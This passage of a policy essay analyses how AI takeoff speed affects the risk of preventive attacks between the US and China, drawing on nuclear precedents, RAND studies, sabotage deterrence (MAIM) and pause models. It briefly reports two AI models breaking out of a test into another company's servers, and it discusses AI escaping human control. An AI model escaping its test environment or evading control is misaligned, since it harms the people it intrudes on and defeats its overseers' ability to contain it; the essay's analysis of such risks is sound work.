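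The law can also show how long a follower's factories might keep it ahead. Suppose the follower in the earlier example makes 3,000 drones a month from month 21, while the leader makes 1,000 a month from month 24, each 16 times as lethal as the follower's. The leader matches the follower once it has a quarter as many drones, which happens in month 33, when it has 9,000 and the follower has 36,000. The follower therefore has the stronger force for a year, despite having worse AI. If it realises its advantage is temporary, it has the same reason to attack as a software leader whose lead is about to expire.

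The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy. Cheap short-range drones might never reach the battle, and a leader could bomb the factories that make them. Cheap drones could also help whichever side has fewer conventional forces. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that such drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power whose forces are larger than its own.

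Better software can also improve drones that a country already has. If an update doubled the quality of every drone on both sides, the side with more drones would still win. If only one side had the update, it would need just a few weeks to test and install it, and it would gain the most if it already had a large fleet.

RAND's findings on hiding are another reason to doubt that better analysis alone would bring a quick victory. AI could combine satellite images, radar and radio signals faster than people can, but it could also help forces hide by directing swarms of decoys, faking radio traffic and timing troop movements to avoid satellites. Even enormous computing power doesn't guarantee that AI could combine signals from many sensors in time.

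RAND expects organisation to matter as much as technology, so the advantage may go to the country that adapts its forces best rather than the one with the most advanced algorithm. Even a country that leads in AI may adapt poorly. For example, an air force whose officers built their careers on a few expensive jets may resist buying thousands of drones that it expects to lose in combat.

### Cyber operations

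Cyber operations are the main exception to the long delay in fielding new weapons, because a cyberweapon is software. It needs no factory and can be copied in seconds. A military still has to learn how a target's systems work and check that an attack will have the intended effect, but it can do much of this on computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that armed forces will be able to do much more with AI that hacks faster and more cheaply than humans.

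If a leader needed one month to prepare such an attack and was nine months ahead, it could attack up to eight months before the follower had equally good AI. The follower could start improving its defences earlier with the AI it had, but some flaws would take years to fix. Operators of power and water systems often leave known flaws in place because they can't shut the systems down, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

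RAND is more optimistic about defence in the long run. AI could write software with fewer flaws for attackers to exploit, although the AI guarding a network could become a target too. Organisations would benefit only as they replaced their old software. They would have years to do so in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one a leader could attack systems written long before the AI existed.

It is much less certain that a cyberattack could make one power dominant. Engineers can often restore a network within days or weeks, so the attacker would have to follow up within that time, probably with forces it already had. Some damaged power-grid equipment can take years to replace, but a country without electricity may still have an army, and possibly nuclear weapons that don't depend on the grid.

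Followers can also use cyberattacks to lengthen the leader's fielding lag. In the example with a 15-month lag, the leader's force would be ready six months before the follower's defence. An attack on the leader's factories that delayed the force by seven months would let the follower finish first.

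## Whether governments would strike

In the bargaining model, a state that expects a large, sudden loss of power attacks while it still can. Rivals' nuclear programmes have put several governments in roughly that position. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and later watched China build one, but it attacked neither country. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes elsewhere, but almost always in countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

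### The American nuclear monopoly

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a realistic America would destroy any unreliable country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, said the West should present its demands to Moscow before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

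The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known proposal. He believed that nuclear war was coming unless an international authority controlled atomic weapons, and that Stalin would accept such an authority only under pressure. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused. He expected the threat to work. In a 1948 letter he accepted that if it failed, the Soviet army might ruin Western Europe, but he thought the war would still be worth fighting. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, explaining that you can't threaten someone unless you're prepared to have your bluff called.

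An ultimatum of this kind is meant to solve the commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have given up its bomb programme while it was weak, and inspectors would have kept it from starting again. But the threat had to be believable, and the United States had very little to carry it out with. It had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of them was ready for use. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and in 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

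In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the current war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee concluded that this would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The American stockpile grew to about 170 bombs in 1949, so the United States acquired enough bombs for this inadequate plan around the time its nuclear monopoly ended.

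Truman seems never to have seriously considered a preventive war. His government had sent most of its soldiers home, its European allies would have suffered first, and nobody had a plan for occupying the Soviet Union. Officials also thought such a war was wrong. NSC-68, a 1950 review of American strategy, said a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to succeed.

They also thought they had more time. Groves had expected the monopoly to last as long as 20 years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency named mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

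Calls for war increased after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the air force suspended a general who told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of this period, is named for the idea that America's remaining nuclear advantage was losing value every year. In 1954 a military study group suggested considering a deliberate war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower soon approved a policy that rejected preventive war, despite the doubts he had expressed to Dulles the year before.

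The American nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent for a temporary lead in AI. The United States didn't know how long its lead would last, spies were shortening it, and the bomb was invented long before the country had a force that could win a war with it. An AI leader might be able to shorten the delay between inventing a weapon and fielding it, for example with a cyberweapon that needs no factory. It might also fear that its rival would overtake it and become dominant, whereas Americans in 1949 mostly expected the Soviet Union to catch up. But a strike would be riskier today because rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union didn't have in 1948.

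### China's bomb

President Kennedy was more tempted to use force than Truman had been. He regarded a nuclear-armed China as one of the worst dangers of the decade. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs his government's deliberations from declassified documents. Military planners considered sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion by Taiwan's forces. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

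Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance of power, because American forces would remain vastly superior. He also argued that bombing would delay China by a few years at most, might miss important facilities and would be politically damaging. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting for another reason.

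China tested its bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so a raid based on their intelligence might have hit the wrong plants.

The doubt about finding every target also applies to AI. A data centre is easier to find than a secret uranium plant, but a trained model can be copied to another building in hours, and bombing would not destroy what researchers already know. Robert Johnson's main argument applies much less. He recommended restraint because he thought the shift in power would be small, and a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to be decisive would not have that reason for restraint.

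China already had nuclear weapons by 1969, which makes its conflict with the Soviet Union that year more like a rivalry between today's AI powers. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them. It may have been trying to frighten China into negotiating, and border talks did begin in October.

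Three decisions not to attack are weak evidence that governments would hold back. Even if each government had a 30 percent chance of striking, all three would hold back about a third of the time.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who argues for a quicker transition to AGI, and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for wider patterns. They examined pairs of states between 1941 and 2000 in which the possible target had no nuclear weapons. They counted serious plans to attack the target's nuclear facilities as well as actual attacks, because attacks are rare.

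Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider it:

- The two states had fought each other violently before.
- The country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two governments had very different foreign policy interests.

American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, and the two governments disagree about a great deal, so the first and third conditions hold whichever country attacks. The second would make an American attack on China more likely than the reverse. But the sample leaves out targets with nuclear weapons, so the statistics can't show how much the fear of nuclear retaliation would reduce the risk of an attack.

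Past attacks on nuclear facilities suggest that it matters a great deal whether the target country already has nuclear weapons. The Allies attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied German nuclear research during the Second World War. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the American-led coalition bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian ones in June 2025. None of the countries targeted in these attacks had nuclear weapons. Iraq was an exception in 1991, when it fired missiles towards nuclear-armed Israel's reactor at Dimona, but a large coalition was already bombing Iraq, and the missiles missed.

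Several of these attacks happened during wars that had begun for other reasons, which is when Lyndon Johnson's advisers had said they would reconsider. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest something similar could happen with AI. Taiwan supplies much of the world's advanced chips, and they think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Data centres might then become targets even if neither government would have started a war over them.

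Attacks can also fail to stop a rival's programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined nuclear weapons programme. Iraq took years to make much progress, but a country that lost a data centre might resume work within weeks by moving its best model to another data centre.

### RAND's four variables

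In their RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when AGI might lead a government to attack. They assume that technical progress continues and examine the political consequences. Clark quotes their framework's four variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

The risk of a strike is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be quick and the first country to build AGI will stay ahead. The risk is smaller if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind can still hope to catch up.

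A government would strike only if it believed that force would prevent its decline. If AGI requires enormous data centres, a few strikes might do a lot of damage. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend building data centres that are dispersed, hardened and able to replace one another.

At worst, an attack could escalate to a general war that leaves the attacker as badly off as the decline it feared would have left it. Between nuclear powers, this risk is the strongest reason for restraint.

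A government has more reason to attack if it thinks conflict is inevitable because its rival, once stronger, would start a war or make intolerable demands. It has less reason if it thinks it could live with a stronger rival.

The framework fits the nuclear cases fairly well. The table applies it to three of those cases and to an AI rivalry, using rough judgements that aren't RAND's.

| | Expected shift in power | Chance that an attack would work | Cost | Was later conflict expected? |
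|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Large, but thought to be years away | Low with so few bombs | A war across Europe | By some officials |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Small | Good for a delay of a few years | Mainly political | Not as a result of the bomb |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Very large | High against a single reactor | Low | Yes, by Israel's prime minister |
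| United States and China, AI | Anything from small to overwhelming | Unclear | Possibly nuclear war | Disputed in both countries |

Only Israel had a strong reason to attack on all four variables, and only Israel attacked.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a government is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, reaches the same two conclusions. The second makes sense within the framework. Before anyone has AGI, a country that is behind has to risk war on the basis of a forecast, while a country that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have new weapons that would reduce its losses in an attack. However, the best historical test of this second case is the American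 nuclear monopoly, and the United States did not go to war to keep it.

An attack would become plausible if leaders held several beliefs at once. In a passage Clark quotes, the RAND researchers describe leaders who expect a decisive and irreversible shift that leaves them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and who believe they can use force without starting a general war. Suppose a government needs four such beliefs and has a 40 percent chance of holding each. If the beliefs are independent, its chance of holding all four is less than 3 percent. At 70 percent each, that chance rises to 24 percent. In practice these beliefs tend to go together, since a leader who fears a rival is more likely to assume the worst about its technology, so the chance of holding all four is probably higher than these figures.

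Delaney's much more alarming estimates, described earlier, don't necessarily contradict RAND's, because he included cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which a government can try without deciding to start a war. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran didn't respond with open war.

### Reasons for doubt, and an exception

Rendall and his co-authors are also sceptical of preventive war, for the reasons given earlier, but they are less reassured than Burdette and Demelash because they think leaders' views could change. They note that states have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Leaders who could see an intelligence explosion under way would struggle to keep dismissing superintelligence or to regard the rival's work as harmless.

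Governments might still doubt that an attack would end the rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a government that doubted them would have to consider striking data centres in China or the United States. A government that saw the intelligence explosion would think such a strike more necessary, but the strike would be no safer.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doesn't think it's obvious whether it's better to teach policymakers how powerful AI may become, since leaders who believe it are more likely to attack. But Rendall and his co-authors write that governments left complacent may also underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. Telling leaders about both AI's potential power and this danger might help, because a leader who expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable sees less to gain from building it first.

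### What American leaders say

"Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for companies to slow down. He said people warning about the technology were bringing up things that "won't happen" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later he compared their fears to hoaxes and refused to put "brakes" on AI. He also said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and gave the size of the lead as a reason not to cooperate (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

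On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. The government adopted the name before deciding what it meant, so the order is poor evidence that anyone in the White House expects AI far beyond human ability.

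Taken at face value, these statements don't suggest that the US is about to attack. Trump thinks winning matters enormously, but he also thinks the US is comfortably ahead, and a country whose lead isn't shrinking can wait. The statements may be more dangerous for what they suggest to Beijing. If the leading country says that the winner takes everything, that its lead is large and that there will be no cooperation, the country behind has reason to expect a large shift in power and a rival that intends to exploit it.

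In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States risks provoking China into a race it does not yet seem determined to run.

Trump's tone had changed somewhat by November. Around the time he met Chinese president Xi Jinping, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) discusses this remark alongside recent Chinese writing on the subject.

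### What Chinese officials and journals say

Four days before that remark was reported, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

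People disagree about how much the article reveals about the leadership's views. *Qiushi* speaks with more authority than an academic journal, and its editors print such a warning deliberately. But readers could also take the article as the journal's own view, and jacquesthibs notes that it doesn't call for AI development to slow down. The translation is also uncertain. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers understand it that way. A burst might be any rapid progress, even if AI isn't improving itself.

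The November warning had a precedent. In July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the servers of the company Hugging Face, a commentary on the website of the official journal *Qiushi* (Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 2026) said that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. It argued against giving up AI in response, and criticized America's market-led approach for putting too little emphasis on safety.

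A month earlier, Yang Jianlei (2026) had taken a very different view in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), he called AI a production tool with no independent consciousness. He thought both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgement. A leader who agreed with him would see little reason to risk a war over an AI laboratory in California.

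The November warning hasn't obviously become standard language either. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), a *People's Daily* article of 1 December on building safe and controllable AI, listed loss of control along with false outputs, misuse of data and deepfakes. It quoted Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, but didn't mention an intelligence explosion. Zhang runs a provincial academy of social sciences, so the omission is only weak evidence of Beijing's views.

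China's security officials seem more concerned about the AI that armies already use than about superintelligence. In April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* that the technology contest between great powers was one of six kinds of threat to China. Trivium China (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's role in intelligence, targeting and combat in the war with Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare. These are reasons to build better military AI whether or not anyone reaches superintelligence.

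Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI has changed even the economy very much. Responding to Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", Jiang Yuhao argued that AI had raised productivity mainly in data centres and software, and hardly at all in other American industries, ChinaTechNews reports. China's foreign ministry more politely said it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

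Chinese companies may be ahead of their government here. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they expect AI to become as capable as people and to improve itself, but they don't expect it to give anyone the decisive advantage that would make a rival's success intolerable.

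The *Qiushi* warning about AI turning against humanity could raise or lower the risk of an attack. A government that feared this would have less reason to race. But it would also have a reason to stop an American project even if it trusted American intentions completely, because a superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would endanger China too. The nuclear record has no comparable motive, because a Soviet bomb threatened the United States only if Soviet leaders might use it.

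### How long it takes to be convinced

Governments have usually taken a long time to decide whether to strike. The United States deliberated for more than a year and a half over whether to attack China's nuclear programme. In October 1980, after long discussion, Israel's cabinet approved a raid on Iraq's reactor, and its aircraft attacked the following June. An AI takeoff lasting six months could be over before a government had finished a similar debate.

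Before striking, a government would also have to be convinced that a rival's AI will soon be decisive. Suppose it initially gives this a 5 percent chance and won't risk war until it thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. Every three months its intelligence agencies report new evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Its estimate rises to 14 percent after the first report, 32 percent after the second and 59 percent after the third, so it becomes willing to act after nine months. By then a six-month takeoff would be over, while a four-year takeoff would have more than three years left.

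A fast takeoff would probably produce stronger evidence. If each report were ten times as likely when the claim was true as when it was false, the government's estimate of the probability that the claim was true would be 34 percent after three months and 84 percent after six. The government would be convinced just as the takeoff ended. It could act in time only if it started out less sceptical, received reports more often or had plans ready.

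A slow takeoff gives leaders time to become convinced of the danger, but also time to find out that they were wrong. If better AI kept appearing and the military balance barely moved, they would lower their estimate of the danger. Even if they became convinced, they might still see each year's shift as too small to justify a nuclear risk, as Robert Johnson did with China's first bombs. Burdette and Demelash expect less pressure to attack if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

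The risk of a strike is most worrying if takeoff starts slowly and finishes fast. Leaders would spend several years learning to take superintelligence seriously, then see research accelerate sharply while they still had a few months to act. Unlike the governments of 1949, they would already believe the lead was about to matter, and they might have prepared an attack in case it did.

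## Which agreements could hold at each speed

Governments that fear each other's AI but don't want a war need an arrangement that each will keep as their relative strength changes. Proposals range from threats of sabotage to a joint pause. Some need years of negotiation or reliable inspections, some work best between rivals of similar strength, and some depend on leaders believing that AI could escape human control. A fast takeoff leaves little time to negotiate or inspect, though it might frighten leaders more.

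### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to destroying data centres. The paper predicts that states will make such threats anyway and recommends ways to make them less dangerous.

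*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) details the recommendation. States would tell each other which AI projects they wouldn't tolerate and respond to violations in steps, starting with mild sabotage. They would let each other check what their data centres were doing and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that nobody could disrupt them. The clearest limit would be on fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation.

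Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The state therefore has to notice the project, decide that it is a bid for dominance and damage it in time. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years. Even if they are right, the government in the earlier example, which took nine months to become convinced of the danger, would be too late to stop a six-month project. It could act on weaker evidence, but then it would sometimes attack ordinary research.

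A slow takeoff gives rivals more time but makes the limit harder to apply. If AI did half of a company's research one year, 60 percent the next and 70 percent the year after, no single year would look like the start of a bid for dominance. Delaney points out that the United States could create this ambiguity deliberately by enlarging its data centres and training runs a little at a time. MAIM probably works best in a takeoff that lasts a year or two and visibly speeds up.

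### What the critics say about MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The table gives their main doubts about MAIM and the replies.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja in reply |
|---|---|---|
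| A nuclear launch clearly crosses a line | AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when to respond | Autonomous AI research is a usable line, and vague threats can also deter |
| States can see an attack coming | A state could hide a project, or rivals could misjudge what its AI can do | Inspections would make projects easier to see |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise an attack's origin | Fear of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who would carry it out |
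| Retaliation is almost certain to work | The victim could rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere | Today's data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and chip supplies are fragile |
| Both sides understand the rules | Most people see training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous | Norms will change as officials grasp the danger |

The reply that vague threats can still deter is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke it to retaliate. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous.

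The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A government that hid its role in an attack would run less risk, but would find it harder to make clear what it wanted the victim to stop doing.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates criticisms that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had made earlier. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other's laboratories almost obsessively and might start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, since spies and military hackers would prepare such attacks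 with or without MAIM. They are probably right about the preparations, but a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would find it harder to do nothing when it was unsure whether a project was dangerous.

The RAND researchers also ask why the threat of sabotage would make anyone stop. A country that would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader, sabotage succeeds four times in five, and being sabotaged leaves the leader 10 worse off than stopping. Racing is then worth 20 − 8 = 12 on average, while stopping is worth 0. The leader stops only if the rival also threatens something worse or offers something worth more than 12, such as limits on the rival's own programme.

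Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They say MAIM would still slow such a state by making it spend money on protecting its data centres, and that the state's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Delaney thinks a rival worried enough to commit sabotage would probably also accept limits on itself, which makes a bargain possible. He gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after serious Chinese sabotage. Combined with his earlier estimates, this implies about a 25 percent chance that MAIM delays AI by at least six months and a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to give in.

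### Reassurance before the lead is decisive

Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals before it has a decisive advantage. A promise alone would be weak because of the power shift problem described earlier, so they look for ways to penalize domination or make it impossible.

The United States could make breaking its promise costly by putting assets in escrow that it would then forfeit. But in a fast takeoff followed by explosive growth, the United States might soon be able to give up the deposit without much loss. A deposit equal to 10 percent of the American economy today would equal only 1 percent after the economy had grown tenfold.

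To make domination impossible, the United States could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, or that refuses to use them against other countries even when its operator orders it to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It would reassure rivals completely if they believed it, but it faces several obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably.
- Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and also rule out secret ones.
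- An AI that only did ordinary science might still invent something that the United States could turn into a weapon.
- Each AI would have to pass the guarantee on to the systems it helped design.

The last obstacle grows with every generation of AI. If the guarantee has a 95 percent chance of surviving each new generation, it has only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. Fast and slow takeoffs might involve the same number of generations, but in a fast one inspectors might have weeks instead of years to check each.

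Less ambitious measures are available sooner. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. A company could remove the rule later, but rivals might notice and take it as a warning. Regular diplomacy would also help, since a rival worried about a change in American intentions could keep checking them. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might be convincing, though none would be enough alone.

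The US government can't provide all of this reassurance alone, because companies build the AI. Rivals may not see much difference between the government and those companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A president's promise would therefore mean little to Beijing if an American company announced the next month that it was racing to superintelligence.

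A company can change a model specification in days, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on what an AI can do may take several years to develop. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably replace a company's research staff in 2027, those chips won't be ready for the start of the takeoff. They might be ready for the later years of a slow one.

### When both sides would keep a pause

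Roussel and colleagues ask when a pause would hold without enforcement because each state prefers it. In their model, described earlier, a leader and a follower each choose once between a pause and a faster race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The pause is temporary, so one state eventually builds superintelligence and gains the advantage.

The outcome depends mainly on two quantities:

- P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It starts at 50 percent for equals and rises with the capability gap.
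- C is how bad a catastrophe would be. On this scale, winning safely is worth 1, losing completely to a rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly certain that superintelligence is possible, the formulas reduce to two conditions. The follower keeps a mutual pause if

C > 5.2P − 1,

and the leader pauses even when the follower races if

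C > 19.7(1 − P) − 1.

If neither condition holds, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If both hold, both states pause (Safe Harmony). If only the follower's condition holds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise (Trust). If only the leader's condition holds, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it (Subversion).

The table shows the values of C that produce each outcome.

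| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: only the follower races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Equally matched rivals can keep a mutual pause if they think catastrophe is moderately bad, but until C reaches 8.9 they might also race because they mistrust each other. When one rival is far ahead, mistrust matters less because the leader is willing to pause alone. The main difficulty is then the follower, which would probably lose the contest after a pause and so has more reason to gamble.

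The model doesn't include takeoff speed, but speed can change the numbers used in it. A slow takeoff might leave the loser better off by giving it time to adopt the winner's technology. If the loser kept 30 percent of what the winner gained, two equally matched states could keep a mutual pause whenever C was above 0.8, instead of 1.6. A fast takeoff might be riskier. If racing carried a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold for a mutual pause would fall to 0.6. But mutual racing would remain possible up to a C of about 21, because in this model a state that takes more risks also gains more speed.

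Whether an agreement could hold depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results. Both are weak evidence about the current American government's views, since Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and later dismissed similar fears. *Qiushi*'s warning and Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super" are more recent signs of concern, but neither shows that leaders would give up a lead because of it.

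The model also leaves out cheating. A pause can be in both states' interests and still collapse if neither can tell whether the other has paused.

### Slowing down by agreement

A negotiated slowdown, the approach in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, would turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. It could give other measures the time they need, but governments would have to agree to it before the takeoff had gone far. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on limiting nuclear missiles in November 1969 and signed the first agreements two and a half years later, in May 1972. A six-month takeoff would be over long before talks of that length could finish, so negotiators would need most of the terms ready in advance.

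Inspectors could start with large data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity and give off a lot of heat. They would also have to look for small hidden sites, because even these could give a cheater a lead. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a site with 4 percent of a country's AI chips could do research at a fifth of full speed. If full speed is ten times the ordinary rate and the agreement holds everyone to the ordinary rate, the cheater would advance twice as fast as a country that complies, gaining a lead of one year of ordinary progress every year. Finding the site within six months would limit the lead to about six months of ordinary progress.

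If the agreement instead allowed both countries to do research at three times the ordinary rate, research at that hidden site would be slower than legal research. But a looser agreement would give safety researchers less time. Negotiators would have to weigh the time gained from a strict limit against the greater reward for breaking it.

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can respond. The simplest response is to speed up too. In RAND's repeated race games, that can be enough to sustain restraint when AGI is approaching slowly. If a cheater could become dominant before its rival caught up, the agreement would need a quicker penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as that penalty. They also argue that states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. On this view, MAIM could lead to a treaty and then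 help enforce it. But the threats needed to get governments to negotiate could start the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### A cartel of leading AI powers

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspectors could easily separate military AI from civilian AI, and they propose an "AI cartel". In a cartel, producers usually limit supply and keep newcomers out. If the United States and China formed one for AI, they could restrict other countries' and private groups' access to chips and models while continuing their own programmes.

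Such a deal would be easier to check in some ways than a mutual pause. Members could monitor chip exports and public model releases without inspecting each other's military laboratories. As Fearon points out, they also share an interest in keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. But Chinese companies gain customers around the world by letting anyone download their models, so China would have to give up a commercial advantage. Each member would also be tempted, as in other cartels, to sell a little more than it had promised.

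A cartel would be most useful in a slow takeoff, when more countries would have time to become serious competitors. In a takeoff lasting months, few newcomers could catch up, and the main danger would be competition between the members. If one member pulled far ahead, the other might arm its allies with AI to restore the balance, so the members would probably need to stay close in AI capability for the cartel to last.

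### Preparing without knowing the speed

Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan, AGI Rideout, draws on the developments that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. They want leaders to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The United States could begin preparing without anyone else's consent. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens, so these preparations could also help later agreements last.

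Even a strategy that doesn't depend on takeoff speed takes time to prepare before takeoff begins. Backup copies, spare equipment and emergency plans could help within months. Rebuilding a power grid so that cyberattacks can't disable it would take years. If a fast takeoff started in 2027, the United States would have to rely on whatever preparations it had finished by then.

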